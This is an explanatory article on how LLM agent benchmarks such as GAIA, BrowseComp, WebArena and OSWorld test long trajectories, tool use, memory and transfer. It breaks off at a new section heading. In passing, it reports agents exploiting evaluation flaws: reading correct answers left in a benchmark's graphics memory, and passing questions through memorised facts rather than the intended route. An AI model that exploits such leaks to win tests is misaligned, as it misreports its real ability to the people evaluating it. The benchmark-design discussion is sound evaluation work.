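# What benchmarks for LLM agents measure of long trajectories, tool use, persistent memory and transfer between tasks, and what they leave out

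## What an agent benchmark is, and how to tell what it covers

An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, works through a task in steps. The model reads the task, requests an action such as a web search or a computer command, reads the result and chooses the next action, until it finishes or runs out of time. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, so that researchers can compare agents under the same conditions. These benchmarks now cover shopping, travel booking, office work, software repair and scientific research.

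*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers would like agents that get better over weeks of work in one code base or with one set of data. Such work involves long trajectories (a trajectory is the full sequence of actions and results in one attempt), tool use, memory that lasts from one session to the next, and transfer of what the agent learned on one task to another. Few benchmarks test all four, and working out which ones a given benchmark tests takes some care.

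In most tests of language models until about 2022, the model answered a question in a single step and a program marked the answer. MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, worked this way. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the best models eventually scored so high on such tests that the scores no longer separated them. WebShop, a simulated online store, appeared in 2022. It was followed in 2023 by Mind2Web, which used recorded web pages, then WebArena, which used working websites, and SWE-bench, which gives agents real bug reports from public software projects. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) argues that the move from recorded pages to working sites mattered because a wrong click on a working site changes what the agent sees next and can spoil every later step, while a wrong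 click on a recorded page has no consequences. Scores on these newer tests have also climbed quickly. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, rose from 40% to over 80% in one year.

### The parts of a benchmark

Every agent benchmark has a task, an environment, a harness and a grader. The task is an instruction with a criterion for success. The environment is whatever the agent acts on. The harness is the program that gives the model its prompt and tools, executes its tool calls and returns the results. The grader determines whether the attempt succeeded.

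An invented example illustrates them. The environment is the order database of a small bookshop, and the task is to send Mara Lindqvist's open order to her office instead of her home. The agent starts with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function. This one runs a customer search with her name as the argument and returns a customer number and two addresses. A second call lists her orders, and only number 5512 is still open. The agent then tries to change the address and gets an error, because the warehouse has locked the order for packing. It searches the shop's help pages and finds that staff must release a locked order before editing it. It releases the order, changes the address with its sixth tool call, and reports in a closing message that the parcel will go to the office.

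*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines a trajectory as a sequence of triples (A, E, O), where A is an action, E is the state of the environment, including the log of the interaction so far, and O is an observation. Each action depends on the previous state and observation, each observation depends on the action and the current state, and a fixed rule updates the state. The run ends when the agent submits an answer, the user signals a stop or the agent reaches the goal. A single-answer test is the special case with one turn, in which the model can only reply.

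Since results vary from run to run, careful testers repeat each task. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed at least once in three tries about 98% of the time, but will succeed in all three only about 42% of the time. The first figure matters if someone can pick out a successful attempt, and the second matters if no one can.

An agent benchmark score reflects both the model and the harness. Guo and colleagues looked at 20 models with results under three or more harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 13.6 percentage points. The harness may not account for all of that gap, because these were public leaderboard entries, which can also differ in prompts and budgets. The harness matters a good deal for memory, since it often does the storing.

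### Three kinds of grader

The simplest grader compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. It is inexpensive to run and suits questions with one short, stable answer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists the ways it can fail. It can reject a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference. If it only checks whether the reference appears somewhere in the reply, it can also accept a reply that lists every possibility.

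Another kind of grader inspects the environment at the end instead of reading what the agent wrote. In the bookshop example, it would check that order 5512 has the office address and that no other order changed. Software benchmarks do much the same when they run tests on the agent's final code. This method catches agents that report changes they never made. But it can fail an agent that reaches an acceptable end state the designer didn't foresee. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. The method also passes an agent that does nothing when the correct outcome is no change.

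When a task has no single right result, such as a research summary or a tactful reply to a customer, a person or a language model scores the attempt against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Human experts set the standard but are slow and expensive. A model is faster, but its scores can change from one run to the next, and Anthropic advises checking them regularly against human judgment. A rubric can also cover the trajectory, such as whether the agent confirmed the customer's identity before changing the order. The other two graders normally check only the final result.

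### Allowing, requiring and isolating a property

A benchmark can allow or require each of the four properties, or isolate its effect. It *allows* a property if an agent can use it but can also pass without it. It *requires* the property if no agent can pass without it. It *isolates* the property's effect by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without it. Zhu and colleagues use a strict version of the requirement, which they call task validity. A task should be solvable if and only if the agent has the capability being tested.

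| Property | The benchmark allows it if | The benchmark requires it if | The benchmark isolates it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long trajectories | the limits on steps and time are generous | later steps depend on the results of earlier ones and no short route exists | testers run chains of similar steps at several lengths |
| Tool use | the harness offers tools | the model cannot know the answer, or the goal is a change that only a tool can make | testers switch the tools on and off |
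| Persistent memory | the agent can save information between sessions | the harness clears the context and a later session depends on something only an earlier one revealed | testers keep the store in one run and empty it in the other |
| Transfer | the agent meets tasks in sequence and keeps its experience | success depends on a pattern that only earlier tasks reveal | testers compare stateful runs, which keep experience, with stateless runs, which wipe it before each task |

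A benchmark can have one of these properties and lack another. *MemDev-Bench*, discussed below, isolates the effect of memory, but on tasks that agents often solve without it. Another benchmark may require memory but not show whether a failed agent forgot something or reasoned badly.

Tool use is the easiest of the four for a benchmark to require. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides it into deciding whether to call a tool, choosing the right one, and supplying the right arguments with the right values. An agent must do all three to change a database, but it can pass a "search" task about a published fact without searching if the model learned the answer in training.

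Persistent memory is information stored outside the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) that survives the end of a session. Many supposed tests of it give the agent a long record of past conversations and then ask questions. If the record fits in the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once, the harness can paste it all in, and the agent never has to decide what to keep or how to find it again. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also makes this objection to single-session agent benchmarks, arguing that longer-term memory is "not causally required" when the earlier history fits in the window.

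Many records fit in a model's context window. *MemMachine* (2026) reports that conversations in LoCoMo, a widely used memory benchmark, are 16,000 to 26,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). *ZenBrain* (2026) reports an experiment with 500 questions on records that averaged about 105,600 tokens, within the model's window of 128,000. The model answered 52.2% of the questions correctly when given the whole record. Using a memory system that fetched five stored items per question was cheaper but less accurate, with 47.7% correct on about 1/110 of the text. *Ground Truth First* (2026) similarly reports that the full record tied or beat the best memory system over its shortest span of history.

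*MemMachine* counters, with evidence from LoCoMo, that memory systems can beat the full record even when it fits in the context window, because models attend poorly to the middle of a long text. That may well be right, but the advantage then comes from selecting what the model reads. Selection is useful to measure, but it doesn't require knowledge to outlast a session. To require that, a benchmark has to withhold the old record. He et al. did part of this when building their web-search tasks by discarding questions that an agent could answer in a single interaction.

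Isolating the effect of memory requires a comparison run. On 133 programming tasks in *MemDev-Bench* (2026), agents without memory solved 35.3%, and agents with the best memory system solved 42.6%. The benchmark also separately counts the tasks solved only with memory and those solved only without it, which a net score combines. *MemDerive* (2026) uses three reference runs: one with no history, one with all of it, and one with exactly the events that contribute to the answer. The last is especially informative because a failure there can't be due to the agent's memory.

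Transfer is the change in performance on one task caused by experience with another, and it can be negative. The bookshop agent uses memory if it recalls Mara's office address next week. An example of transfer would be releasing a different customer's locked order at the first attempt because the agent learned the rule on Mara's order. Transfer can come through memory or through changes to the model's weights, and *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning in agents to include both.

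Asawa and colleagues reject chaining tasks from existing benchmarks to test whether an agent learns. If an agent works through a hundred unrelated bug reports and keeps notes, even perfect notes on the first report will not help with the second, beyond perhaps some familiarity with the harness. A flat score would therefore not show whether the agent can learn, and a rising score would be hardly better evidence, since the later reports might just be easier. Asawa and colleagues instead want tasks that share a structure the model could not have learned in training, feedback that lets the agent discover that structure, and a starting score well below the maximum.

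They then measure the *gain* on each task:

gain = score in the stateful run − score in the stateless run

If an agent scores 0.7 on the eighth task with its experience from earlier tasks and 0.5 without it, the gain is 0.2. A stronger agent that scores 0.9 both ways shows no measurable gain from experience. Even when the gain is clear, its cause is not, because a continued session contains old transcripts, reusable code and general insights. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds runs in which the agent receives insights it wrote on relevant earlier tasks, shuffled insights, or no insights.

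Clearing leftover data before each task, as Zhu and colleagues advise, is good practice for ordinary benchmarks. One benchmark left the correct answers in the computer's graphics memory, where agents could read them. But a complete reset also removes whatever the agent learned from earlier tasks, so designers of a task stream have to remove leaked answers while keeping the agent's experience.

### Measures of length

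Researchers measure a task's length in actions, tokens, machine time or the time a person needs to do it. Only the last is a property of the task itself, since the other three are measured on a particular run and change with the agent.

Action counts are hard to compare because one action may be a mouse click or a script that renames a thousand files. Token counts depend heavily on how much the agent has to read. In *MemoryArena*, web-search and mathematics tasks both have up to 16 linked subtasks, but the search trajectories average 122,400 tokens and the mathematics trajectories 18,100.

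An agent can use fewer tokens and still take more machine time. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-5.3 Codex, tested on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under a harness called Mux, read a median of 238,700 tokens per attempt and took 5.5 minutes. Under another harness, Terminus 2, it read 58,400 tokens and took 8.9 minutes. The likely reason is that it wrote 20,500 tokens under Terminus 2 but only 5,700 under Mux, and models write much more slowly than they read. Machine time also includes waiting, for example while a program compiles.

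The best-known measure in human time comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It times skilled people on each task, fits a curve relating those times to an agent's success rate, and uses the curve to estimate the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading this figure as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions, so a task that takes a person eight hours may not produce an especially long trajectory. The estimates are also imprecise. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026)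 covers newer models.

Many short tasks do not add up to a long one either. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

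## Question-answering benchmarks that require search and tools

One way to test tool use is to give an agent a question whose answer it has to look up, then grade only that answer. Researchers have made such questions much harder since 2018. HotpotQA questions require combining two Wikipedia passages, GAIA questions add browsing, files and calculation, and BrowseComp questions are about facts that take a long search to find.

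### Combining two Wikipedia passages

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), which is older than LLM agents, tests whether question-answering programs can combine facts from more than one text. Crowd workers read pairs of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia and wrote 112,779 questions, most of which require both paragraphs to answer.

Most of the questions are bridge questions, where the reader must identify one thing before looking up another. An example is a question about the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of "Apple". The paragraph on Mother Love Bone identifies him as Andrew Wood, and a paragraph on the album *Return to Olympus* connects Wood to the band Malfunkshun. About a quarter are comparison questions, such as whether two rock bands had the same number of members.

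In the easier version, the model gets ten paragraphs, including the two it needs. In the "full wiki" version, it has to find those two among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. Yang and colleagues scored answers by exact match and by F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. Their model reached an F1 of 59.0 with ten paragraphs and 34.4 with all of Wikipedia. The people who wrote the questions reached an F1 of 91.4 when their answers were scored against other workers' answers, but they had the right paragraphs in front of them. Most of the model's drop came from bridge questions. Comparison questions name both of their subjects, so the right paragraphs are easy to find.

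*ReAct* (2022) turned this into an agent test by giving a language model three actions. Search returns the opening sentences of a Wikipedia article or suggests similar titles, lookup finds the next sentence on the page that contains a given string, and finish submits the answer. The runs are short. *ExpeL* (2023) allowed at most seven steps, and *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) set a depth limit of six. The tree search paper used 100 randomly chosen questions and reported 55% exact matches for one version of its agent. With a sample that small, the margin of error is about ten points either way.

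HotpotQA allows tool use but doesn't always require it, since a model may already know both facts from training on Wikipedia. Yang and colleagues also estimated that 6% of the questions they sampled could be answered from only one of the two paragraphs.

### Browsing, files and calculation

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that people find tedious but not conceptually difficult. Some come with a spreadsheet, an image or a sound file. Others require the agent to visit several websites and then do a calculation. The answer is always a number, a few words or a short list. The prompt specifies the format, and a program checks for a near-exact match with the correct answer.

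Each question must have a single correct answer, so two new people independently answered each of 623 draft questions. About 68% needed no changes, and the researchers repaired or removed the rest. They sorted the questions into three levels, based loosely on the number of steps and tools the question writers had needed.

| Level | Questions | Steps for a person | People's score | People's average time | GPT-4 without tools | GPT-4 with plugins |
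|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | usually up to 5 | 93.9% | 6.8 min | 9.1% | 30.3% |
| 2 | 245 | about 5 to 10 | 91.8% | 10.5 min | 2.6% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 75 | any number | 87.3% | 17.7 min | 0% | 0% |

These first scores come from 2023. The researchers chose GPT-4's plugins by hand for each question, so the scores in the last column are closer to a best case than to what an agent would have managed alone.

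One Level 1 question concerns a clinical trial of *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in acne patients between January and May 2018. It asks how many people actually enrolled, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The question's writer needed eight steps and eight minutes in a web browser. An agent with a search tool and a browser could take the same route:

1. It searches the web for "nih" and gets a list of links.
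2. It opens the NIH home page.
3. It searches that site for "h pylori acne".
4. It narrows the results to clinical trials.
5. It opens the record of the trial on *H. pylori* and acne.
6. It checks that the trial ran from January to May 2018.
7. It opens the record's table view.
8. It finds the line for actual enrolment and reads the number 90.

The route takes at least six tool calls and two careful readings, but the grader receives only the final answer, "90". An agent would also get full marks if it skipped the date check, read the number off a different trial with 90 patients, or remembered it from training. An agent that did the first seven steps perfectly but then copied the planned enrolment instead of the actual one would get no marks, unless the two were equal.

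Shortcuts of this kind appear in GAIA's examples. One question asks where a set of Vietnamese specimens described in a 2010 paper ended up. GPT-4 with browsing correctly answered "Saint Petersburg" after a single search, because the paper's title includes the city. Mialon and colleagues also found that GPT-4 without web access solved some questions that people had needed a browser to answer, mostly because it had memorized facts needed for the intermediate steps. They acknowledge that GAIA does not evaluate how an agent reaches its answer, and explain that many approaches can be correct and there is no simple way to grade them.

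GAIA also limits what the agent can do to its environment. The agent may click through websites, but no question requires it to upload a file, post a comment or book a meeting, so a mistake rarely does lasting damage.

The live web makes results harder to repeat. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) chose 27 Level 1 GAIA questions as a test case for measuring uncertainty because an agent may get the same question right in one run and wrong in the next. Published GAIA scores can also come from different sets of questions. *SCOPE* (2025) used the 165 validation questions because the answers to the test questions are not public. *ReThinker* (2026) used 103 text-only validation questions. Level 3 questions make up 12% of that subset, compared with 16% of the full benchmark, so its mix of levels is somewhat easier, even apart from the lack of images and audio.

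### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released BrowseComp in 2025. It has 1,266 questions with short answers that take persistent searching to find. If a question describes a person by five characteristics that each fit thousands of people, no single search will return the name. The agent has to decide which clue narrows the field most, collect candidates and rule out those that don't fit. But once it has the right name, a few lookups can confirm all five clues.

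A language model usually grades the agent's answer by comparing it with the reference answer. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) identifies GPT-4.1 as the official grader. The agent also states its confidence as a percentage, so testers can check whether its confidence matches its accuracy.

BrowseComp scores have risen quickly. Steel.dev, which compiles published results, lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 77.9% in December 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored 91.2%. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so a score near 91% has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, and chance alone could explain the order of these four models. The benchmark is saturated for the best models. OpenAI's results table doesn't include HotpotQA or GAIA.

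BrowseComp still separates weaker models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists Inkling, another open model, at 77.1% and the Indian model Sarvam-105B at 49.5%. Researchers have also built harder or less static sets. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026) adds more languages and questions that involve images, and EvoBrowseComp has questions whose answers change over time.

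The harness has a large effect on these scores, partly because a long search can overflow the context window. *Jais 3* (2026) describes one remedy, "discard-all", in which the harness deletes all earlier tool calls and results when the context reaches 95,000 tokens, and the model then continues the task. Steel.dev lists Qwen3.5-397B at 78.6% with a discard-all strategy and 69.0% with simple context folding, which trims the record instead of clearing it. It also lists Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents.

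The success of discard-all suggests that a long BrowseComp run may work partly as a series of fresh attempts at the same question. An agent that finds the right person on its fourth attempt may not need anything from the first three, so BrowseComp rewards long trajectories without always requiring the agent to build on its earlier work.

### Replacing the live web with fixed documents

An agent may fail a BrowseComp question because it searched badly, because its search engine missed the right page, or because it misunderstood the page it read. These causes are hard to tell apart on the live web. *HyperBrowseComp* points out that testing a model with its developer's built-in search evaluates the model and the search system together.

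*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives every agent the same 100,195 documents to search. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model each BrowseComp question with its answer and had it find web pages that supported the answer. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking that the pages established every clue, and looked for more pages where they did not. This left 830 of the 1,266 questions. To make the search difficult, the researchers split each question into about seven simpler ones, ran those through Google and added the results as distractors. On average, a question has 6.1 documents with evidence and 76 distractors.

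Because the documents are fixed, researchers can change one part of the system at a time. Chen and colleagues compared BM25, a classic method that matches keywords, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which matches texts by meaning. Each search returned the beginnings of five documents. In another test, they skipped the search and gave the model all the documents that contained evidence.

| Model | Correct with keyword search | Correct with search by meaning | Correct when given the evidence | Searches per question (by meaning) |
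|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | not reported | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% | 0.9 |

Newer models score higher, but the differences within each row are still informative. A better search engine alone raised GPT-5's score by 14 points. GPT-4.1 beat Qwen3-32B by 25 points when both had to search but by only 10 when both received the evidence, so most of the gap came from searching. Qwen3-32B often didn't search at all, although it was instructed to. Letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents raised its score from 35.4% to 43.6%.

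The test with the evidence supplied slightly overstates how well the models read, because it removes the irrelevant pages. In real research, recognising such pages is much of the work of reading.

The fixed collection also allows new kinds of comparison. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) compared agents that used a search index with agents that searched the same documents with ordinary terminal commands. Scores from different papers may still not be directly comparable, because researchers can attach any search system to the collection. *Jais 3* used Qwen3-Embedding-8B and allowed up to 100 turns, while *ArcticSwarm* combined keyword search with search by meaning and then re-ranked the results.

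This control makes the benchmark less realistic. The 436 missing questions include those for which neither o3 nor the students could assemble the evidence, so the remaining ones may be easier than the full set. The collection of 100,195 documents is also tiny compared with the web. When Chen and colleagues enlarged it to 9.8 million documents, their conclusions about the search methods held. But they tested only two agents, both of which scored about 10% or less, so the result is weak evidence about strong agents. *CORE* (2026) goes further with a variant of the benchmark containing 553 million documents.

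### What scoring only the answer leaves out

Graders rarely disagree about a short answer, and marking only the answer leaves the agent free to use a method that the question's writer didn't think of. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find information about an AI model. Web searches returned only superficial descriptions. With a wider set of tools, the agent queried a catalogue of AI models directly and got the full record. A grader that required web searches would have marked down this better method.

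How far guessing can inflate a score depends on the form of the answer. A guesser has a 50% chance of getting a yes-or-no question in HotpotQA right, but nobody would guess the answer to one Level 3 question in GAIA, "White; 5876", which gives an astronaut's surname and the minutes he spent in space. Recall from training is harder to rule out because it depends on the model as well as the question. Running the same model without tools gives an estimate of its effect. GPT-4 scored 9.1% on Level 1 of GAIA this way. Testers would have to repeat that check for each new model, especially once questions and answers have leaked onto the web, which a later section covers.

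Some designs recover part of the route by grading evidence as well as answers. HotpotQA already did this in 2018. Its crowd workers marked the sentences that support each answer, and a program could be scored on naming them:

joint precision = answer precision × evidence precision

joint recall = answer recall × evidence recall

joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall ÷ (joint precision + joint recall)

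Precision is the share of a program's output that is correct, and recall is the share of the correct material that the program returns. The Malfunkshun question has five supporting sentences. A program that answers it correctly and names four sentences, three of them right, has an evidence precision of 0.75 and an evidence recall of 0.6. Its joint F1, which scores the answer and evidence together, is 0.67 despite the perfect answer. On the full-wiki test, the original model had an F1 of 34.4 for answers alone and a joint F1 of 17.9.

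BrowseComp-Plus returns to this idea by checking the documents that an agent cites. With the better search method, 83% of GPT-5's citations pointed to documents that people had marked as evidence. Checking citations can catch an unsupported answer, but it doesn't show how many dead ends the agent explored or whether it found the evidence before or after settling on its answer. The benchmark also measures how far an agent's stated confidence is from its accuracy. The average gap was about 55 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 9 for GPT-5. Accuracy alone doesn't show this gap, which matters to users who can't check an answer.

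A single score also doesn't show how an agent's accuracy changes with longer runs. Li and colleagues tested agents on questions from BrowseComp and other benchmarks, raising the limit on context and starting a new run for each limit. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell, and answers to individual questions changed between right and wrong. Some of this is ordinary variation between runs, but the researchers attribute part of it to the growing record of each run, which seemed to interfere with reasoning that had worked in shorter runs.

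Most of these tests also make choosing a tool easy, because they offer only a few. Li and colleagues ran 124 BrowseComp questions with the usual search tools and again with a large mixed set that included tools for coding and customer service. GPT-5's score fell from 45.0% to 27.4% with the larger set, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 16.2% to 23.1%. The standard BrowseComp set-up barely tests whether a model knows which tools to ignore, which is evidently a separate skill.

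All four benchmarks start each question afresh, so they don't require persistent memory or transfer. A harness can add them, as when *ExpeL* gave its agent written insights from earlier HotpotQA questions, but an agent can pass without such insights. The questions also have little in common except that they require searching. Later researchers have linked BrowseComp-Plus questions into tasks that span several sessions, and others use short-answer questions to test what an agent remembers of past conversations.

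## Simulated households, shops, websites and desktops

Unlike a search question, a task in a simulator requires the agent to change something, such as an object's location or the contents of a website's database, and the grader checks whether the change happened. The earliest simulators in this section describe a small world in text, while the later ones run real software.

### Household chores and school experiments in text

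*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) takes household tasks from a 3D simulator called ALFRED and rebuilds each scene as a text game. The agent may have to put an object somewhere, put two of the same kind somewhere, examine an object under a lamp, or clean, heat or cool an object before putting it away. There are 3,553 training tasks and 274 test tasks, of which 140 use rooms from training with the objects rearranged and 134 use new rooms. The agent has eleven kinds of command, and a run ends after 50 steps.

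In one of the sample runs, the agent gets a list of the drawers, basins and other places in a bathroom, and an instruction to put a clean cloth in the bathtub.

| Command | Result |
|---|---|
| go to drawer 5 | the drawer is closed |
| open drawer 5 | it contains a candle |
| close drawer 5 | the drawer closes |
| go to countertop 1 | there are two cloths, a soap bottle and a candle |
| take cloth 1 from countertop 1 | the agent holds the cloth |
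| go to sinkbasin 1 | the basin is empty |
| clean cloth 1 with sinkbasin 1 | the cloth is clean |
| go to bathtubbasin 1 | the tub contains a bar of soap |
| put cloth 1 in/on bathtubbasin 1 | the game ends in success |

The three wasted commands on the drawer don't affect the score, because the game only checks for a clean cloth in the tub. The agent still has to react to what it sees, since a version that received only its own past actions, without observations, solved none of the tasks.

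The text version leaves out much of what makes housework hard for a robot. Washing a cloth takes one command in text but a series of movements in 3D. Shridhar and colleagues' agent, which predates today's LLM agents, solved 35% of the tasks in new rooms in the text version and 10% in 3D, where it had to work from camera images. Giving it perfect object recognition and navigation raised the 3D figure to 26%.

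*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) is a larger text world with simple physics, chemistry and biology. It has ten connected locations, up to 200 types of object and 25 actions. The actions and objects combine into about 200,000 possible commands at each step, most of them pointless. The 30 tasks come from elementary school science and include boiling a substance, growing fruit and testing whether a material conducts electricity. Each task has 10 to 1,400 variations, 7,200 in all, with different substances, starting points and furniture. Runs stop after 100 steps.

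Each task is scored from 0 to 1, with partial credit for subgoals such as turning on the stove, so the average score is not the share of tasks completed. The best average in the first experiments was 0.17, achieved by a network with 1.5 million parameters that learned by trial and error in the simulator. Two language models with 11 billion parameters, trained on recordings of correct solutions, averaged 0.08.

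Some ScienceWorld tasks come in pairs that can help distinguish recalling a fact from finding it by experiment. In one conductivity task, the material is a named object, such as a metal fork, and an agent that knows metal conducts can skip the experiment. In the other, the material is "unknown substance B", so the agent has to build a circuit and see whether the bulb lights. The first agents struggled even to find their way between rooms, so they were too weak for the comparison to be informative.

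### Buying a product that fits an instruction

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, copied 1.18 million product listings from Amazon into a simulated store and had crowd workers write 12,087 shopping instructions. One asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The agent can type a search or press a button on the page, and the run ends when it buys something. The grader then compares the purchase with the request:

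reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + price met) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

The type match is close to zero if the agent buys a different sort of product, and "price met" is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The sneaker request has two attributes (waterproof and soft-soled), one option (the colour) and a price limit. An agent that buys waterproof, soft-soled sneakers for 70 dollars in red meets three of these four requirements and earns 0.75. Yao and colleagues report both the average reward, multiplied by 100, and the success rate, which counts only rewards of 1. The success rate is more informative, because a crude program that searched for the whole instruction and bought the first result averaged 45.6 points but succeeded only 9.6% of the time.

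The best model in 2022 succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the human experts, who were the best seven of 13 trained crowd workers. The experts visited 11.3 pages on average, and up to 114, while the model with the highest average reward visited about five. Choosing a product was harder than searching for one, since a program that knew the grader's criteria and tried every product and option in the search results succeeded 85.4% of the time with only the original instruction as its search text.

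A WebShop agent benefits from remembering products it has already looked at, but only until it buys one. He et al. later used WebShop to build linked shopping tasks in which earlier purchases matter for later ones.

### Working websites and a full desktop

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides working versions of an online store, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and a store management system, with data copied from real sites. It also includes a map, a calculator, a notepad and a copy of Wikipedia. Annotators wrote 241 task templates and filled in the blanks to make 812 tasks. The agent can click, type, scroll, switch tabs and open web addresses. In one task, it has to find the art museums in Pittsburgh on Wikipedia, work out an efficient route between them on the map, and write the route into a file in a code repository.

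*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended this from the browser to a whole computer. Its 369 tasks use a Linux desktop with a web browser, an email program, an office suite, an image editor and other ordinary software. The agent sees screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. It can also declare a task impossible, which is the correct answer for some tasks.

Both benchmarks use scripts to check the result. In OSWorld, a task such as deleting Amazon's cookies from the browser would run as follows:

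1. The harness starts a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) from a saved snapshot and opens the programs the task needs.
2. The agent works until it declares that it has finished or reaches the step limit, which was 15 in the first experiments.
3. The harness does any necessary tidying, such as saving an open file.
4. A script copies the browser's cookie file out of the virtual machine.
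5. A checking function searches the file for Amazon's cookies and returns 1 if there are none.

The agent may reach that state through menus, keyboard shortcuts or a terminal command. Writing such checks is laborious, and OSWorld has 134 different checking functions. WebArena also uses scripts to inspect databases and page contents. For questions such as when the user last bought shampoo, WebArena compares the agent's reply with a reference answer, using GPT-4 to judge replies whose wording can vary.

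| Benchmark | Best agent at release | People | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 14.41% (2023) | 78.24% | 71.6% (OpAgent) |
| OSWorld | 12.24% (2024) | 72.36% | 83.5% (Claude Opus 4.8, on OSWorld-Verified, by June 2026) |

The later WebArena score comes from Steel.dev, and the later OSWorld score from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). An agent could score above the human figure on either benchmark. *WebATLAS* (2025) argues that people completed only 78% of WebArena because many of its tasks are impossible, and it uses WebArena-Lite, a quality-controlled subset of 165 tasks. Opus 4.8 beat the human figure for OSWorld on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, so the two scores are not exactly comparable.

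WebArena scores also depend on the version and the grader. WebArena-Verified (2025), a revision, checks recorded network traffic as well as the agent's reply. *Environment Maps* (2026) tried both kinds of grading and found that the older kind wrongly passed some tasks. *Surfer 2* (2025) used a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges for part of its grading. Tasks can also become unavailable over time, even in a self-hosted benchmark. *Web$hell* (2026) ran only 789 of the 812 tasks because the Wikipedia copy could no longer be downloaded.

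### Longer work on the same kinds of software

*OSWorld 2.0* has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for those in the original OSWorld. In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It reads the company's guide, collects receipts from email and charges from a bank site, and finds the employee's details in an old report. While it works, a new email changes what it should claim. The documents also contain an inconsistency that the agent can resolve only by asking the user, simulated by another language model.

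The grader checks the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% of the partial credit but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks, at about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 earned 49.5% of the partial credit and fully completed 13.0% of the tasks, at about $26 per task. The strongest agents completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and no agent completed any that take more than 163 minutes.

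That decline alone does not show that agents lose track of long tasks. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would pass all of them only 25% of the time, and less often if there were more checkpoints. The trajectories are better evidence, because they show that agents handled individual clicks and commands well but forgot stated constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task and guessed when they should have asked. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes.

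The number of steps in these runs depended on the harness. Opus 4.8 took 191 steps per task when each step allowed one tool call. When it could send several calls at once, it took 103 steps but made 482 calls.

*ChainWorld* (2026) creates long runs with less effort by joining compatible OSWorld tasks, which already have graders. *OSWorld 2.0* avoids this so that the difficulty comes from steps that depend on one another. *WebChoreArena* (2025) similarly includes website tasks that require information from pages the agent visited earlier. Its annotators call these tasks memory-intensive, but the agent only has to remember the information within one session.

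Other successors cover phones and mixed interfaces. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists MobileWorld, whose 201 phone tasks average 27.8 steps, and WeaveBench, whose 114 tasks combine a graphical desktop with code and a command line. A language model does part of the grading in some newer tests. For *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 11.5% of the total score and simulated the user. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) ran the same benchmark with one model, Qwen3.7-Plus, as agent, judge and simulated user.

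### Games without instructions

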